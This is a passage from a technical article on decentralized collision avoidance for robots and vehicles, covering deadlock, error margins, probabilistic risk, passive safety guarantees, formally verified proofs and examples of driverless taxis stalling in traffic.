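A small random perturbation to the robots' movement can break the symmetry between two robots in an open hall. The robots stay safe if the controller adds the perturbation to the desired motion before checking the fallback, but two robots with no room between them may collide if the controller adds it to the motor command after the check. Grover and colleagues reject random perturbations because nothing guarantees that the deadlock won't return. Perturbations hardly help in a narrow corridor, because random movement would have to carry one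 robot backwards all the way to the end.

Two robots on crossing paths can avoid deadlock if one speeds up and the other slows down. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) presents a method that does this without changing either robot's direction. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) extends the idea to groups of any size, without messages or assigned priorities.

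Each of their agents works out when it and a neighbour would enter and leave the area where their paths come too close. Suppose two robots, A and B, drive at 2 m/s on paths at right angles and have to stay 2 m apart. The shared area then extends 2 m either side of the crossing. If A is 6 m from the crossing and B is 6.4 m away, A will be in this area from 2 to 4 seconds from now and B from 2.2 to 4.2 seconds, so they conflict. But if A speeds up to 2.5 m/s and B slows to 1.3 m/s, A leaves after 3.2 seconds, before B enters at 3.4.

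To decide who speeds up, each agent updates an internal number z, which is positive if it should speed up and negative if it should slow down:

τż = −ρz + tanh(u·h).

Here h is positive if the agent is on course to arrive first and negative if second, and its size reflects how urgent the conflict is. Tanh bounds the effect, ρ returns z to zero once the conflict is over, and τ sets how fast z changes. The factor u grows as z moves away from zero, so a tiny difference in arrival times quickly becomes a clear order.

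Sinhmar and colleagues prove that this prevents collisions, deadlock and livelock if the sensing range, the agents' ability to change speed and the controller's settings meet certain conditions. The proof does not rely on fallback trajectories.

The method does not solve the corridor problem. The shared area extends d/sin α on either side of the crossing, where d is the required distance and α is the angle between the paths. With a distance of 2 m and an angle of 10 degrees, it extends 11.5 m each way. In a head-on meeting the area becomes infinitely long, so no change of speed can help and one of the robots has to plan a new path.

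If A has priority in the corridor, B can wait outside until A is through. Gregoire proves that a priority order can be safe and free of deadlock if it contains no cycles. But the robots have to know the order before they enter. If they are already face to face, B has to reverse, which the robots in Gregoire's model cannot do.

A separate program can handle yielding, stepping in only when robots reach a stand-off. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), robots normally steer by a learned policy that uses only local observations. When some get stuck, a solver computes a short joint plan for those involved. They carry it out in step with each other, then return to the learned policy. This can free two robots stuck in a corridor, but it requires the robots to coordinate.

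A message-free version could give one robot a temporary destination, such as the side bay behind it. The planner would still check every fallback, so the safety proof would hold. Studt and Schildbach's method would have to recalculate the limit on the fallback's cost for the new destination, and the convergence argument would start again from there. The robots would also need a shared rule for who backs up. If both back up, they may keep meeting in the corridor, a problem called livelock.

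### The space that caution takes up

Even without deadlock, agents lose time and space by always being ready to stop. In Studt and Schildbach's intersection simulation, the 33 m² stopping disc of a vehicle at 3 m/s covers 66 times the area of its body, which is 0.5 m². The size of the disc depends heavily on speed:

| Speed | Radius of the disc | Area of the disc | Time between vehicles in one lane if the discs may not overlap |
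|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0.43 m | 0.6 m² | – |
| 1 m/s | 0.98 m | 3.0 m² | 2.0 s |
| 2 m/s | 2.03 m | 13 m² | 2.0 s |
| 3 m/s | 3.25 m | 33 m² | 2.2 s |

The last column shows that driving faster would not get more vehicles through. A lane would carry about one vehicle every two seconds at any of these speeds, because the larger discs needed at higher speeds offset the gain.

Vehicles can drive much closer together than this because each trims its disc where it overlaps another. Suppose two vehicles drive side by side at 1 m/s, with their centres 2 m apart. Their discs are just clear of each other, so both vehicles draw a line halfway between the discs, parallel to the road. As the vehicles speed up to 3 m/s, their discs grow and overlap, and each vehicle cuts its own disc at this line.

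The cut removes about 10 of each vehicle's 33 m², but the vehicle needs none of that area to stop. Its body takes up 0.4 m of the 1 m it has on its own side of the line, so it can brake in its lane with 0.6 m to spare.

Oncoming vehicles benefit much less. The last line they draw before their discs overlap runs almost straight across the road, and neither vehicle may cross it. If their lanes are 2 m apart, they have to slow to little more than 1 m/s before they can pass at a steady speed.

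### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also get stuck on its own. Researchers call it a freezing robot when it stops because every way forward looks unsafe, although people around it would have let it through. Sinhmar and colleagues explain that this can happen when a robot plans for the worst each neighbour might do.

Suppose a delivery robot needs 4.8 seconds to cross a walkway. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s could reach any point within 7.2 m. If the robot has to allow for all of these movements, it cannot set off while anyone is within about 7 m of its path, even someone walking away. In a busy station it would never cross. Pedestrians who know that the robot always stops also have little reason to make room for it.

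The separation rule makes freezing less likely among agents that follow it, because each robot only has to keep clear of the space its neighbours need to stop. That space does not grow as the robot looks further ahead.

People rarely have this problem in crowds. Sinhmar and colleagues point to studies of pedestrians, who mostly keep to their route and slow down or speed up slightly to let each other pass.

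### Driverless cars that blocked the road

Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, have repeatedly stopped in traffic and stayed there. News reports describe the problems these stops caused for other people but contain little about what the driving software calculated. None of the following cases is known to be a deadlock between automated vehicles.

In August 2025, a Waymo on the I-280 motorway in Redwood City could not get past traffic that had slowed because of a fire. According to *Waymo* (Blasting News, 2026), remote assistance did not solve the problem, and the California Highway Patrol drove the car to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. Waymo's remote staff can make suggestions to the software but do not drive the car.

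In March 2026, witnesses in Culver City, near Los Angeles, filmed Waymos getting stuck while turning right at the same junction over several days. Other drivers had to change lanes to get round them. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* says the cause is unclear. It could be something about the junction or a wider software fault.

On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymos got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* attributes this to traffic, large crowds and unexpected road closures. Some cars stood still for so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove some of them. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), citing the local blog SFist, reports that several more stalled in November when heavy rain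 flooded city streets, in places up to three feet deep.

A stopped car does the most harm when it blocks an emergency response. Police or firefighters had to move a stuck Waymo at least six times by March 2026, sometimes at crime scenes, according to Blasting News. At a hearing in San Francisco that month, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, warned that emergency crews were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance.

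## Measurement error, delay and hidden agents

The proof that compliant agents never collide assumes that each agent detects all its neighbours, knows exactly where they are and moves exactly as planned. Real robots measure distances with cameras or laser scanners, whose readings are always slightly wrong and slightly late.

Even a small measurement error can cause a collision. Two robots of radius 1 m that approach head-on, each moving at 3 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² at most, need 5 m between their centres to stop without colliding. If they measure 5 m but are only 4.9 m apart, they brake as hard as they can and still collide, each moving at about 0.5 m/s.

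### The margin for error and delay

Let ε be the largest error in the measured distance, η the largest error in the neighbour's measured speed, and τ the delay before both robots start to brake. The distance error adds ε to the gap they need. A neighbour that seems to move at speed v may really be moving at v + η, and then stops after

(v + η)²/(2a) = v²/(2a) + vη/a + η²/(2a).

The last two terms are extra stopping distance. During the delay, the robots also come (2v + η)τ closer to each other. The total margin is therefore

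ε + vη/a + η²/(2a) + (2v + η)τ.

Suppose the distance is accurate to 10 cm and the speed to 0.2 m/s, and the delay is 0.1 seconds:

| Cause | Margin at 3 m/s | Margin at 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance error | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Speed error | 0.21 m | 0.41 m |
| Delay | 0.62 m | 1.22 m |
| Total | 0.93 m | 1.73 m |

At 3 m/s, the robots need 5.93 m between their centres instead of 5 m. The delay accounts for two thirds of the margin, so a faster computer may help more than a better sensor.

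A late measurement also causes errors. If a neighbour was moving at 2 m/s when a robot measured it a tenth of a second ago, and has accelerated at 3 m/s² since then, it is now moving at 2.3 m/s and is 1.5 cm further ahead than expected, which puts its stopping point 23 cm further on. Nistér and colleagues likewise describe delay as additional uncertainty about the state of the world when the car acts. They point out that this requires a limit on acceleration, since otherwise a neighbour could be anywhere by the time the car responds.

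### When two robots draw different lines

Message-free planners that divide space also need both robots to draw the same dividing line. Suppose the robots' predicted stopping points are 4 m apart, and each robot sees the other 10 cm farther away than it is. Each draws the line halfway to where it believes the other will stop, which puts the line 5 cm too close to the other robot's stopping point. The regions in which the robots may move then overlap by 10 cm, although each robot has followed the rule. If each stays an extra 5 cm behind its own line, the regions no longer overlap.

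Errors to the side tilt the lines. A sideways error of 10 cm at a distance of 4 m turns a line by about 1.4 degrees. If the two lines turn in opposite directions, they cross, and the overlap grows with distance from the crossing point. Let d be the distance between the stopping points and L the furthest that either robot can get from the midpoint, measured along the line. To cover both effects, each robot needs a buffer of about

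ε/2 + Lε/d.

With L = 1.5 m, this is about 9 cm. If L had no limit, no buffer would be enough.

Speed errors can do more damage in Schildbach's method, because the braking rule rounds the number of steps up. Suppose A heads straight for B at 2.41 m/s, but B measures A's speed as 2.40 m/s. With an acceleration limit of 3 m/s² and steps of 0.2 seconds, A calculates that it will stop in five steps, after 1.2 m. B calculates that A will stop in four steps, after 0.96 m. The 1 cm/s error moves A's predicted stopping point by almost 25 cm, and the allowed regions overlap by about 12 cm. This is likely in practice, because the planner often caps a robot's speed at exactly the values where the number of steps changes.

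*Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* allows for errors in position, but its proof still needs both robots to compute the same line. For robots that cannot communicate, the paper assumes that robot A's estimate of robot B's position is the same as B's own estimate. Both estimates can therefore be wrong, but only by the same error.

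### Disturbances and clocks

Even a robot with perfect sensors may not end up where it planned. A gust of wind can push a drone sideways, and a wet floor can lengthen a robot's stopping distance. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026) adds a buffer to each drone's Voronoi cell to handle such disturbances. The drones use radio to decide which drone flies where, but avoid collisions using only the positions they sense.

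At normal difficulty, each simulated drone has a radius of 1 unit, and noise can shift it by up to 0.14 units per step. The drones plan positions at least 2.28 units apart, so even the worst noise leaves them at least 2 units apart and they don't touch.

This makes one step safe, but the drone may have no acceptable next step. If noise leaves a drone less than 2.28 units from its neighbour, the drone is already inside its own buffer and has to move away. If other drones block its retreat, it may have no permitted position, and the proof no longer applies. The drone then picks whichever of a few options violates the constraints least. Drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 simulated runs. The simulated drones could stop instantly, so they needed no braking distance, and they sensed positions exactly. Horaira notes that any sensing error would have to be added to the buffer.

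A robot that needs several steps to stop can keep a reserve for each of them. If a disturbance can shift it by up to 2 cm per step, a five-step fallback needs a reserve of 10 cm. The first step may use up 2 cm, but the remaining four need only 8 cm, so the rest of the fallback is still valid. A drone hovering in the wind faces a disturbance that never ends, so the drone also needs a controller that keeps bringing it back to its position.

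The assumption of a shared clock can also fail. Schildbach's robots measure each other and draw their lines at the same moments. Suppose instead that B does this 0.1 seconds after A, while A is braking as predicted and B is cruising towards A at 3 m/s. In that time, A's stopping point stays where it was, but B's moves 0.3 m closer to A. B therefore draws its line 0.15 m closer to A than A did, so their regions overlap by this distance.

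An extra 15 cm of separation would cover this disagreement, but the induction also relies on the robots changing their plans at the same time, so this case would still need a new proof. Vielmetti and colleagues' method, R3R, lets agents plan at different times, but they have to send each other their trajectories.

### Confidence intervals and redundant sensors

NVIDIA's Safety Force Field treats inaccurate measurements and outright mistakes differently. Every measured shape, position, speed and acceleration comes with a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the true value. Nistér and colleagues use the least favourable end of each range, so the car assumes that an obstacle is as large, as close and approaching as fast as the ranges allow. They also account for computer rounding errors.

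A confidence interval does not help if the car fails to detect a pedestrian or mistakes a cyclist for a signpost. To guard against this, the car uses at least three separate perception systems. It calculates the constraints for each system and allows only actions that satisfy the constraints for a majority of the systems. The car can then drive on if one system reports an obstacle that isn't there, and it still avoids a real obstacle if only one system misses it.

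The benefit depends on the systems failing independently. If each of the three independently misses a pedestrian once in a thousand cases, at least two miss the same pedestrian about three times in a million. But if low sun blinds two of them at once in one case out of 10,000, that rate is more than 30 times higher.

### Agents that nobody can see

The proof also fails if an agent is hidden. In their August paper, Studt and Schildbach assume that any two agents detect each other if their stopping discs overlap. But a shelf or a parked van can block a sensor's view even if the sensor has enough range.

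Suppose a bend in a narrow aisle keeps two oncoming robots from seeing each other until their centres are 3 m apart. If both are driving at 3 m/s and brake immediately, they still collide, each moving at about 2.4 m/s. To prevent this, each robot can assume that another is just beyond the part of the aisle it can see. Their bodies take up 2 m of the 3 m, which leaves each robot 0.5 m to stop. Each therefore has to slow to 1.7 m/s before the bend, even if no robot is there, and the method works only if both do so.

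The Safety Force Field uses the same idea. Nistér and colleagues assume that there are unseen road users at blind corners and behind parked cars, wherever one could reasonably be, and give them reasonable speed limits. For pedestrians, NVIDIA adds a check called Last Safe Arrival, which does not assume that a pedestrian sees the car before it is in their path.

Suppose a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van reaches the car's path t seconds after coming into view. The car takes r seconds to respond, so it needs a distance of vr + v²/(2a) to stop. If it is farther away than that, it stops in time. If it is closer than vt, its front passes before the pedestrian gets there, although the pedestrian may still run into its side. One of these is true at every distance if

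v ≤ 2a(t − r).

If a car responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², its speed limit is 11.2 m/s (25 mph) when a hidden pedestrian would take one second to reach its path, and about 9 mph when the pedestrian would take half a second. A car that allowed for a sprinting child behind every parked vehicle would have to drive very slowly on many streets, so the guarantee depends on which hidden road users the designers think it is reasonable to expect.

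### Replacing certainty with a probability

All these margins rely on errors having an upper limit. Engineers often model sensor errors with a normal distribution, in which very large errors are rare but possible. Under this model, no finite buffer rules out a collision, so the planner can only keep the probability of a collision below some threshold p.

In the paper on uncertainty-aware Voronoi cells, p limits the chance that either of two robots crosses the line between them. Each robot stays on its own side with a probability of at least √(1 − p), so both do with a probability of at least 1 − p. If a robot's position error has a standard deviation of 4 cm, each robot needs a buffer of about 8 cm for p = 5%, 16 cm for one in 10,000 and 20 cm for one in a million.

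The paper reports simulations of this with up to 32 robots of radius 20 cm, which crossed a circle to the opposite side. In the runs with 32 robots, an average of 28% collided when the buffer was fixed at 2 cm, and none collided when it was calculated with p = 5%. A fixed buffer of 20 cm also prevented every collision, but the robots using calculated buffers finished 14% sooner on average.

*Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance With Model Predictive Path Integral* (Dergachev and Yakovlev, 2025) extends ORCA to robots with noisy sensors and motors. Each robot observes the others' positions and velocities without exchanging messages. Its planner adjusts how it samples random control sequences so that nearly all of them satisfy the ORCA constraints, then tries many and favours the best ones.

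In the simulations, the robots have a radius of 30 cm, and the error in a neighbour's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm along each axis. The planner adds 35 cm to the radius, more than doubling it, to cover this position error with 99.75% probability. It also keeps a margin for errors in carrying out its own commands.

All the robots reached their goals without colliding, whether up to 15 crossed a circle or up to 25 drove between random places. An earlier version that ignored noise had collisions in 15% of the circle runs and 3.2% of the random ones. The new version was slightly slower.

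The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Dergachev and Yakovlev show that each control is safe with a probability of at least about 99.55%, and a robot chooses a new one every 0.1 seconds. If failures were independent and as frequent as this bound allows, a robot that spent ten seconds near a neighbour would have a 36% chance of choosing at least one unsafe control. The planner also inherits ORCA's lack of recursive feasibility.

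### Probabilistic collision states

Inevitable collision states can also be given a probability. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, define the collision probability of a state s as

P(s) = 1 − max_φ ∏_k min_i S_i(k, φ).

Here φ is a manoeuvre the robot could choose, and S_i(k, φ) is the probability that the robot avoids obstacle i during time interval k. For each manoeuvre, the formula takes the probability of avoiding the most dangerous obstacle in each interval and multiplies these probabilities over all intervals. It then uses the manoeuvre with the highest product. If the obstacles' future motion is known exactly, P(s) is 1 precisely when s is an inevitable collision state.

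The formula counts only the most dangerous obstacle in each interval, so it can underestimate the risk. If two obstacles each have an independent 10% chance of hitting the robot in the same interval, the true risk is 19%, but the formula gives 10%. The estimate can also be too high, because the program checks only a limited set of braking manoeuvres.

The estimate also depends on how the obstacles respond. In one simulated scene with three moving obstacles, the collision probability was 40% if they ignored the robot and 18% if they tried to avoid it. A robot that assumes people will step aside will therefore accept states that are much more dangerous if they don't.

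Even if the collision probability is below the threshold at one step, the robot may not have an equally safe option at the next. The induction behind the separation rule no longer works, and small risks add up. If a fleet has 100,000 encounters a day and each carries a one-in-a-million risk of a collision, it can expect one collision every ten days. In the Voronoi example, reducing the risk from one in 10,000 to one in a million takes only 4 cm more buffer per robot, but this assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, and a laser scanner that mistakes a reflection for open space can be wrong by several metres.

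## Guarantees against agents that follow no shared rule

A wider margin protects a robot from bad measurements, but not from a neighbour that ignores the separation rule. Suppose a robot drives into a narrow corridor, then one cart follows it in and another approaches from the far end. If both carts keep coming, they will hit the robot whether it drives on, reverses or stands still. The robot is in an inevitable collision state, even though the corridor was empty when it entered.

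In an enclosed space, a robot that knows only the others' top speed cannot guarantee that any trajectory will stay collision-free forever, as Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) explain in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*. A person who moves at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 2 m after one second, and anywhere in a hall 50 m across after 25 seconds. If the robot required a permanent guarantee, it would have to treat every state, including standing still, as an inevitable collision state.

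A robot acting alone can therefore only promise something weaker than never being in a collision.

### Static, passive and passive friendly safety

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, define three such promises, from weakest to strongest:

- **Static safety:** the robot never hits anything that stands still.
- **Passive safety:** the robot never touches anything, fixed or moving, while it is moving itself.
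- **Passive friendly safety:** the robot is passively safe and also leaves the others enough room to stop before they reach it.

Each guarantee requires a minimum gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle. Let s be the robot's speed, b its maximum braking deceleration and V the top speed of anything around it. For static safety, the gap only has to exceed the stopping distance, s²/(2b).

For passive safety, the robot must also allow for what others do while it brakes. Braking takes s/b seconds, in which an obstacle can come Vs/b closer, so the gap has to exceed

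s²/(2b) + Vs/b.

For passive friendly safety, the obstacle must still have room to stop once the robot is at rest. If it takes up to τ seconds to react and can brake at b_o or more, the gap has to exceed

s²/(2b) + Vs/b + τV + V²/(2b_o).

Take two robots that approach head-on at 3 m/s each, which is also their top speed. Both can brake at 3 m/s², and the second takes up to half a second to react. The first robot needs these gaps between their bodies:

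| Guarantee | Gap if the robot brakes now | Gap if it cruises for another 0.2 s first |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety (second robot parked) | 1.5 m | 2.1 m |
| Passive safety | 4.5 m | 5.7 m |
| Passive friendly safety | 7.5 m | 8.7 m |

Under the separation rule, each robot can count on the other to brake, so a gap of 3 m would be enough if both brake at once. Without the rule, a gap of 4.5 m lets the first robot stop just as the second reaches it, possibly still moving at 3 m/s. With a gap of 7.5 m, the second robot still has 3 m left when the first stops, and it uses half of that distance to react and half to brake.

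Passive safety makes a robot slow in tight spaces. Mitsch and colleagues calculate speed limits for a robot that accelerates and brakes at up to 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 seconds. In a corridor where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, it may drive at 1.48 m/s if nothing else moves, but only 0.77 m/s if others can move at 1 m/s. In a doorway with 25 cm to spare, allowing for moving obstacles lowers the limit from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s.

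The robot can go closer if it also knows how fast the others can accelerate. If the second robot is standing still and can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², it can cover only 1.5 m in the 1 s that the first robot needs to stop. The gap needed for passive safety then falls from 4.5 m to 3 m.

If every agent is passively safe, no two of them collide. Bouraine and colleagues prove this by contradiction. In any collision, at least one agent would have to be moving, but passive safety guarantees that an agent is at rest if it collides. The agents don't need a common braking formula or a way to split the slack between them, because each allows for the worst the other could do.

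### Braking Inevitable Collision States

To make a robot passively safe, Bouraine and colleagues replace the inevitable collision state with a version limited to collisions that happen before the robot stops. A state is a Braking Inevitable Collision State if every braking trajectory available to the robot leads to a collision before the robot comes to rest. The robot has to stay out of these states.

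Checking that a fallback trajectory is safe is difficult because the robot doesn't know where the others will go and cannot see everything around it. The method represents an object with unknown plans as a disc whose radius grows at the object's top speed. It treats any area the robot cannot see, whether behind a van or beyond sensor range, as full of such objects. The area known to be free therefore shrinks from its edges as the robot checks further ahead in time.

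For example, a car at 15 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 2.1 seconds and 16 m to stop. In that time, something just out of sight could come 32 m closer if it also moved at 15 m/s. The car therefore has to see at least 48 m ahead, plus an allowance for its own body. If a parked van cuts its view to 20 m, it has to slow to about 7.5 m/s.

Four properties keep the computation manageable:

- The check ends when the robot stops.
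- A short list of braking trajectories is enough. As with Parthasarathi and Fraichard's checker, a poor list can make the robot reject acceptable states but never accept a bad one.
- Only the edge of the visible area matters, because anything hidden has to cross that edge before it can reach the robot.
- The check can work on a flat map. A car's state consists of two coordinates, its heading, its speed and its steering angle. The checker fixes the last three and works out which positions would be unsafe.

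The fourth property lets a graphics processor do much of the computation. It draws the unsafe positions for each braking trajectory in a different colour, and any position covered by all the colours is a Braking Inevitable Collision State.

The navigation program, PassAvoid, tests a range of controls at every step. It keeps those that avoid a collision during the step and lead to a state from which the robot can still brake in time. The controls it keeps always include the first step of a braking trajectory already known to be safe, so the robot always has at least one control it can use. A robot that starts at rest already satisfies the braking condition.

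Mitsch and colleagues describe the method as validated only by simulation, but Bouraine and colleagues do give a proof, written by hand.

### A compactor and a blind crowd

Bouraine and colleagues ran two simulations in which the robot had no destination and tried to keep moving without giving up passive safety. In the first, which resembles a rubbish compactor, the robot can move only along a line between a fixed object and another closing in on it, so a collision is inevitable from the start.

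As the moving object approached, the robot slowed down, stopped and backed away. It then slowed again as it neared the fixed object behind it. The robot was at rest when the moving object hit it after 7 seconds.

In the second simulation, 22 discs with a radius of 2.5 m moved at up to 15 m/s, ignoring the robot and each other. The robot could see up to 80 m and choose from nine braking trajectories. Over several runs, the robot was at rest in every collision. Bouraine and colleagues do not report how many collisions there were, so the runs support the guarantee but don't show how often a robot would be hit.

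Because PassAvoid plans only one step at a time, it can drive into a collision it could have avoided. A planner that looks further ahead could avoid some of these collisions and keep the same guarantee.

On a laptop of the time, checking a single state took an average of 49 milliseconds with four objects and 138 milliseconds with 22. PassAvoid has to check the state that each control would lead to, so comparing ten controls one after another would take about 1.4 seconds with 22 objects, too long for a car at 15 m/s. Bouraine and colleagues expected faster code and hardware to shorten these times.

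### Machine-checked proofs

Mitsch and colleagues used a computer to check their proofs, as Loos and colleagues did for aircraft. They model the robot and its surroundings as a program that repeats indefinitely. In each round, an obstacle picks any velocity up to V, even if that means reversing direction instantly. The robot then has three options:

- It can brake as hard as possible.
- If it has stopped, it can stay where it is.
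- It can accelerate along a new curve if the gap is large enough.

Both then move continuously for at most ε seconds, the longest the robot may take between decisions. The robot drives only forwards along circular arcs, and its motion follows the same equations as the car's in NVIDIA's patent application.

The theorem for passive safety has the form

start → [program] (s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > 0).

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", p is the robot's position, and o is the obstacle point nearest to it. The formula means that a robot that starts in a permitted state never touches anything while it is moving.

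The proof uses an invariant, a condition that remains true from one round to the next. Here, a moving robot's gap must be more than s²/(2b) + Vs/b. The theorem prover, KeYmaera X, checks this with the same kind of induction used to prove the separation rule, but also covers every instant between decisions. The proof holds for any values of V, b and ε, so a robot with better brakes doesn't need a new proof.

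For passive safety, the researchers wrote 12 lines of hints, and the prover filled in about 52,000 steps in four and a half minutes. Passive friendly safety, which also requires a proof that the obstacle has at least one way to stop without contact, took 45 lines and about 69,000 steps. In that second proof, the obstacle has to brake in a straight line like a real vehicle, because one that could stop instantly would always have enough room.

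Further theorems cover obstacles that change direction any number of times between the robot's decisions, and any number of obstacles, each with its own top speed. Mitsch and colleagues also prove that the robot can cross an intersection if the obstacle there never drops below some minimum speed. Without that condition, the obstacle could stop in the middle and block the robot forever.

#### Sensor and brake errors

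Three more theorems allow for errors in the robot's own position, speed and brakes, as long as each error has a known limit. They change the gap for passive safety in different ways:

- If the measured position can be off by Δp, the robot adds Δp to the gap.
- If the measured speed can be off by Δs, the robot assumes that it is moving at the measured speed plus Δs.
- If the brakes may deliver only a fraction of the force the robot asks for, it multiplies b by that fraction.

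In the example with the 4.5 m gap, a position error of 10 cm adds 0.1 m to the gap, and a speed error of 0.2 m/s adds 0.4 m. Brakes that deliver only 80% of their normal force add 1.1 m, mostly because the other robot keeps approaching while the first takes longer to stop. Each theorem covers one kind of error at a time.

The guarantee also depends on the right value of V, the top speed the robot assumes for other agents. If the robot assumes 3 m/s and a cyclist approaches at 6 m/s, a gap of 4.5 m is too small. Even if the robot brakes immediately, it is still moving at 1.3 m/s when the cyclist reaches it.

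Mitsch and colleagues therefore derive a monitor from the proof. It runs on the robot and checks the measurements and the planner's decisions against the model. If an obstacle moves faster than V or the planner picks an action that the model doesn't allow, the monitor triggers a safe response such as stopping. It can detect that the cyclist is too fast, but it can't add the distance that the robot would need to stop in time.

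### Outmanoeuvring a single adversary

A sufficiently fast and agile vehicle can always avoid one other vehicle, even one that is trying to hit it. Lalish and Morgansen (2012) prove this in *Distributed reactive collision avoidance*. Their method uses the same cone of forbidden relative velocities as the velocity obstacle method. When the vehicle's relative velocity nears the edge of the cone, it accelerates away from the edge as hard as it can.

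Let v₁ and a₁ be the top speed and maximum acceleration of the vehicle, and v₂ and a₂ those of the adversary. The vehicle needs a higher top speed and an acceleration of at least

a₁ ≥ √3 · a₂ · v₁ / √(v₁² − v₂²).

The factor √3 appears because the acceleration limit applies separately along each of three axes, so an adversary that accelerates fully along all three at once reaches √3 times the limit. The rest of the formula accounts for a vehicle at top speed, which has fewer ways to escape because it can turn or slow down but can't speed up.

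A vehicle with twice the adversary's top speed needs twice the adversary's acceleration, and one that is only 10% faster needs more than four times the adversary's acceleration.

The proof also requires that the vehicles not be on a collision course at the start and that the space have no boundaries, such as walls, so that the vehicle can always keep its current velocity.

A second adversary would also break the guarantee. Lalish and Morgansen point out that several adversaries can surround a vehicle's velocity with their forbidden cones, leaving it no safe choice. Even a single adversary can trap the vehicle against others that are merely driving straight ahead.

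Bouraine and colleagues cite earlier guarantees of the same kind, for robots that are several times faster than everything around them or that detect objects from far enough away. They consider such conditions rare in the real world.

### Blame and harm

A passively safe robot can still stop directly in front of a cyclist who has no time to brake, and the cyclist may be badly hurt. This suggests that passive safety is a rule about blame. Mitsch and colleagues describe it that way, calling the robot safe if no collision can happen "where the robot is to blame".

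Stopping often reduces harm. Two robots travelling head-on at 3 m/s each collide at 6 m/s if neither brakes, but at 3 m/s if one has already stopped. Mitsch and colleagues give as one reason for the rule that a stopped robot keeps the impact small. A pedestrian who walks into a stationary robot is unlikely to be hurt much more than by walking into a post.

But stopping can also make a collision worse. Suppose a delivery robot drives at 2 m/s and a cart behind it drives at 3 m/s. If the robot kept driving, the cart would hit it at a relative speed of 1 m/s. A passively safe robot has to stop before the collision, which protects it from blame but raises the impact speed to 3 m/s.

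Mitsch and colleagues address this with a variant called passive orientation safety. The robot is responsible only for obstacles within its field of view, and must always be able to stop inside the area it can see. Any agent approaching from outside that area has to avoid the robot. The robot may therefore drive on when the cart comes up behind, which removes the perverse incentive to stop but makes the cart responsible for avoiding a collision.

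Bouraine and colleagues defend passive safety on the grounds that it is "better [to] guarantee less than guarantee nothing". The robot between two carts shows that they are right to settle for less than a guarantee against all collisions, since no robot can ensure on its own that nothing will ever hit it. But a robot can provide a stronger guarantee than passive safety, called passive friendly safety, without any help. It would leave the cyclist room to stop, provided that the cyclist is paying attention and wants to. Bouraine and colleagues themselves suggest passive friendly safety for applications in which passive safety is too limited.

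Leaving the extra room is practical only if the other agents are slow. The distance is about 2 m for a pedestrian who walks at 1.5 m/s, reacts within a second and can slow down at 2 m/s², but 94 m for a car at 30 m/s with the same reaction time and braking at 7 m/s². A robot in a warehouse or on a pavement can often leave 2 m, and being stationary already prevents much of the harm there. A car on a busy motorway cannot keep 94 m clear on its own, and being stationary offers little protection from an impact at 30 m/s, so its safety has to depend on what other drivers do.

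## Agents whose goals and policies are unknown

A car can depend on other drivers without information about their goals, as long as they brake in time and keep to their lanes.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent's state into an observable part (its position, velocity and size) and a hidden part that only the agent knows (its goal, preferred speed and heading angle). The agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action from its own state and what it observes, is a separate unknown.

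Chen and colleagues assumed that all agents follow the same policy, which leaves only their goals uncertain. They trained a neural network to estimate how long an agent in a given situation would take to reach its goal. In simulations, agents that used the network to choose their velocities reached their goals more than 26% faster than with ORCA. But both agents used the same network during training, so the method offers no assurance about a neighbour that runs different software. Such a neighbour is an opaque agent, meaning that its goal, policy or both are unknown to the agents around it.

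### What the proof needs to know about an agent

The proof that compliant agents never collide assumes a safe start, exact execution, mutual observation, fallbacks that remain valid from step to step, and compliance. None of these premises concerns the agents' goals. As long as a robot keeps its stopping region clear, its neighbours are equally safe whether it is delivering parcels, driving at random or trying to block a doorway.

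In Studt and Schildbach's August paper, an agent's own destination appears in the planner's objective and in the limit on the cost of the agent's fallback trajectory. The proof that the agents stay apart uses neither the objective nor that limit.

Compliance is not one of the paper's six numbered assumptions. It enters because the theorems describe agents that all run the planner and apply its result. It consists of two promises about behaviour:

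- The agent acts only in ways that keep its stopping region clear of the others'.
- It carries out its fallback when nothing else is allowed.

To keep these two promises, a robot must avoid some actions, but its neighbours don't need to know how it chooses among the rest. Its policy can therefore stay unknown, along with its goals, if the neighbours have another reason to rely on the promises. A supervisor can enforce them, or the robot's past behaviour can provide evidence that it keeps them. Without either, the neighbours can stop relying on the promises.

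### Supervisors that check every action

The Simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller, which may be too complicated to verify, with a simpler safety controller that takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it can move the machine only while those actions pass the monitor's checks.

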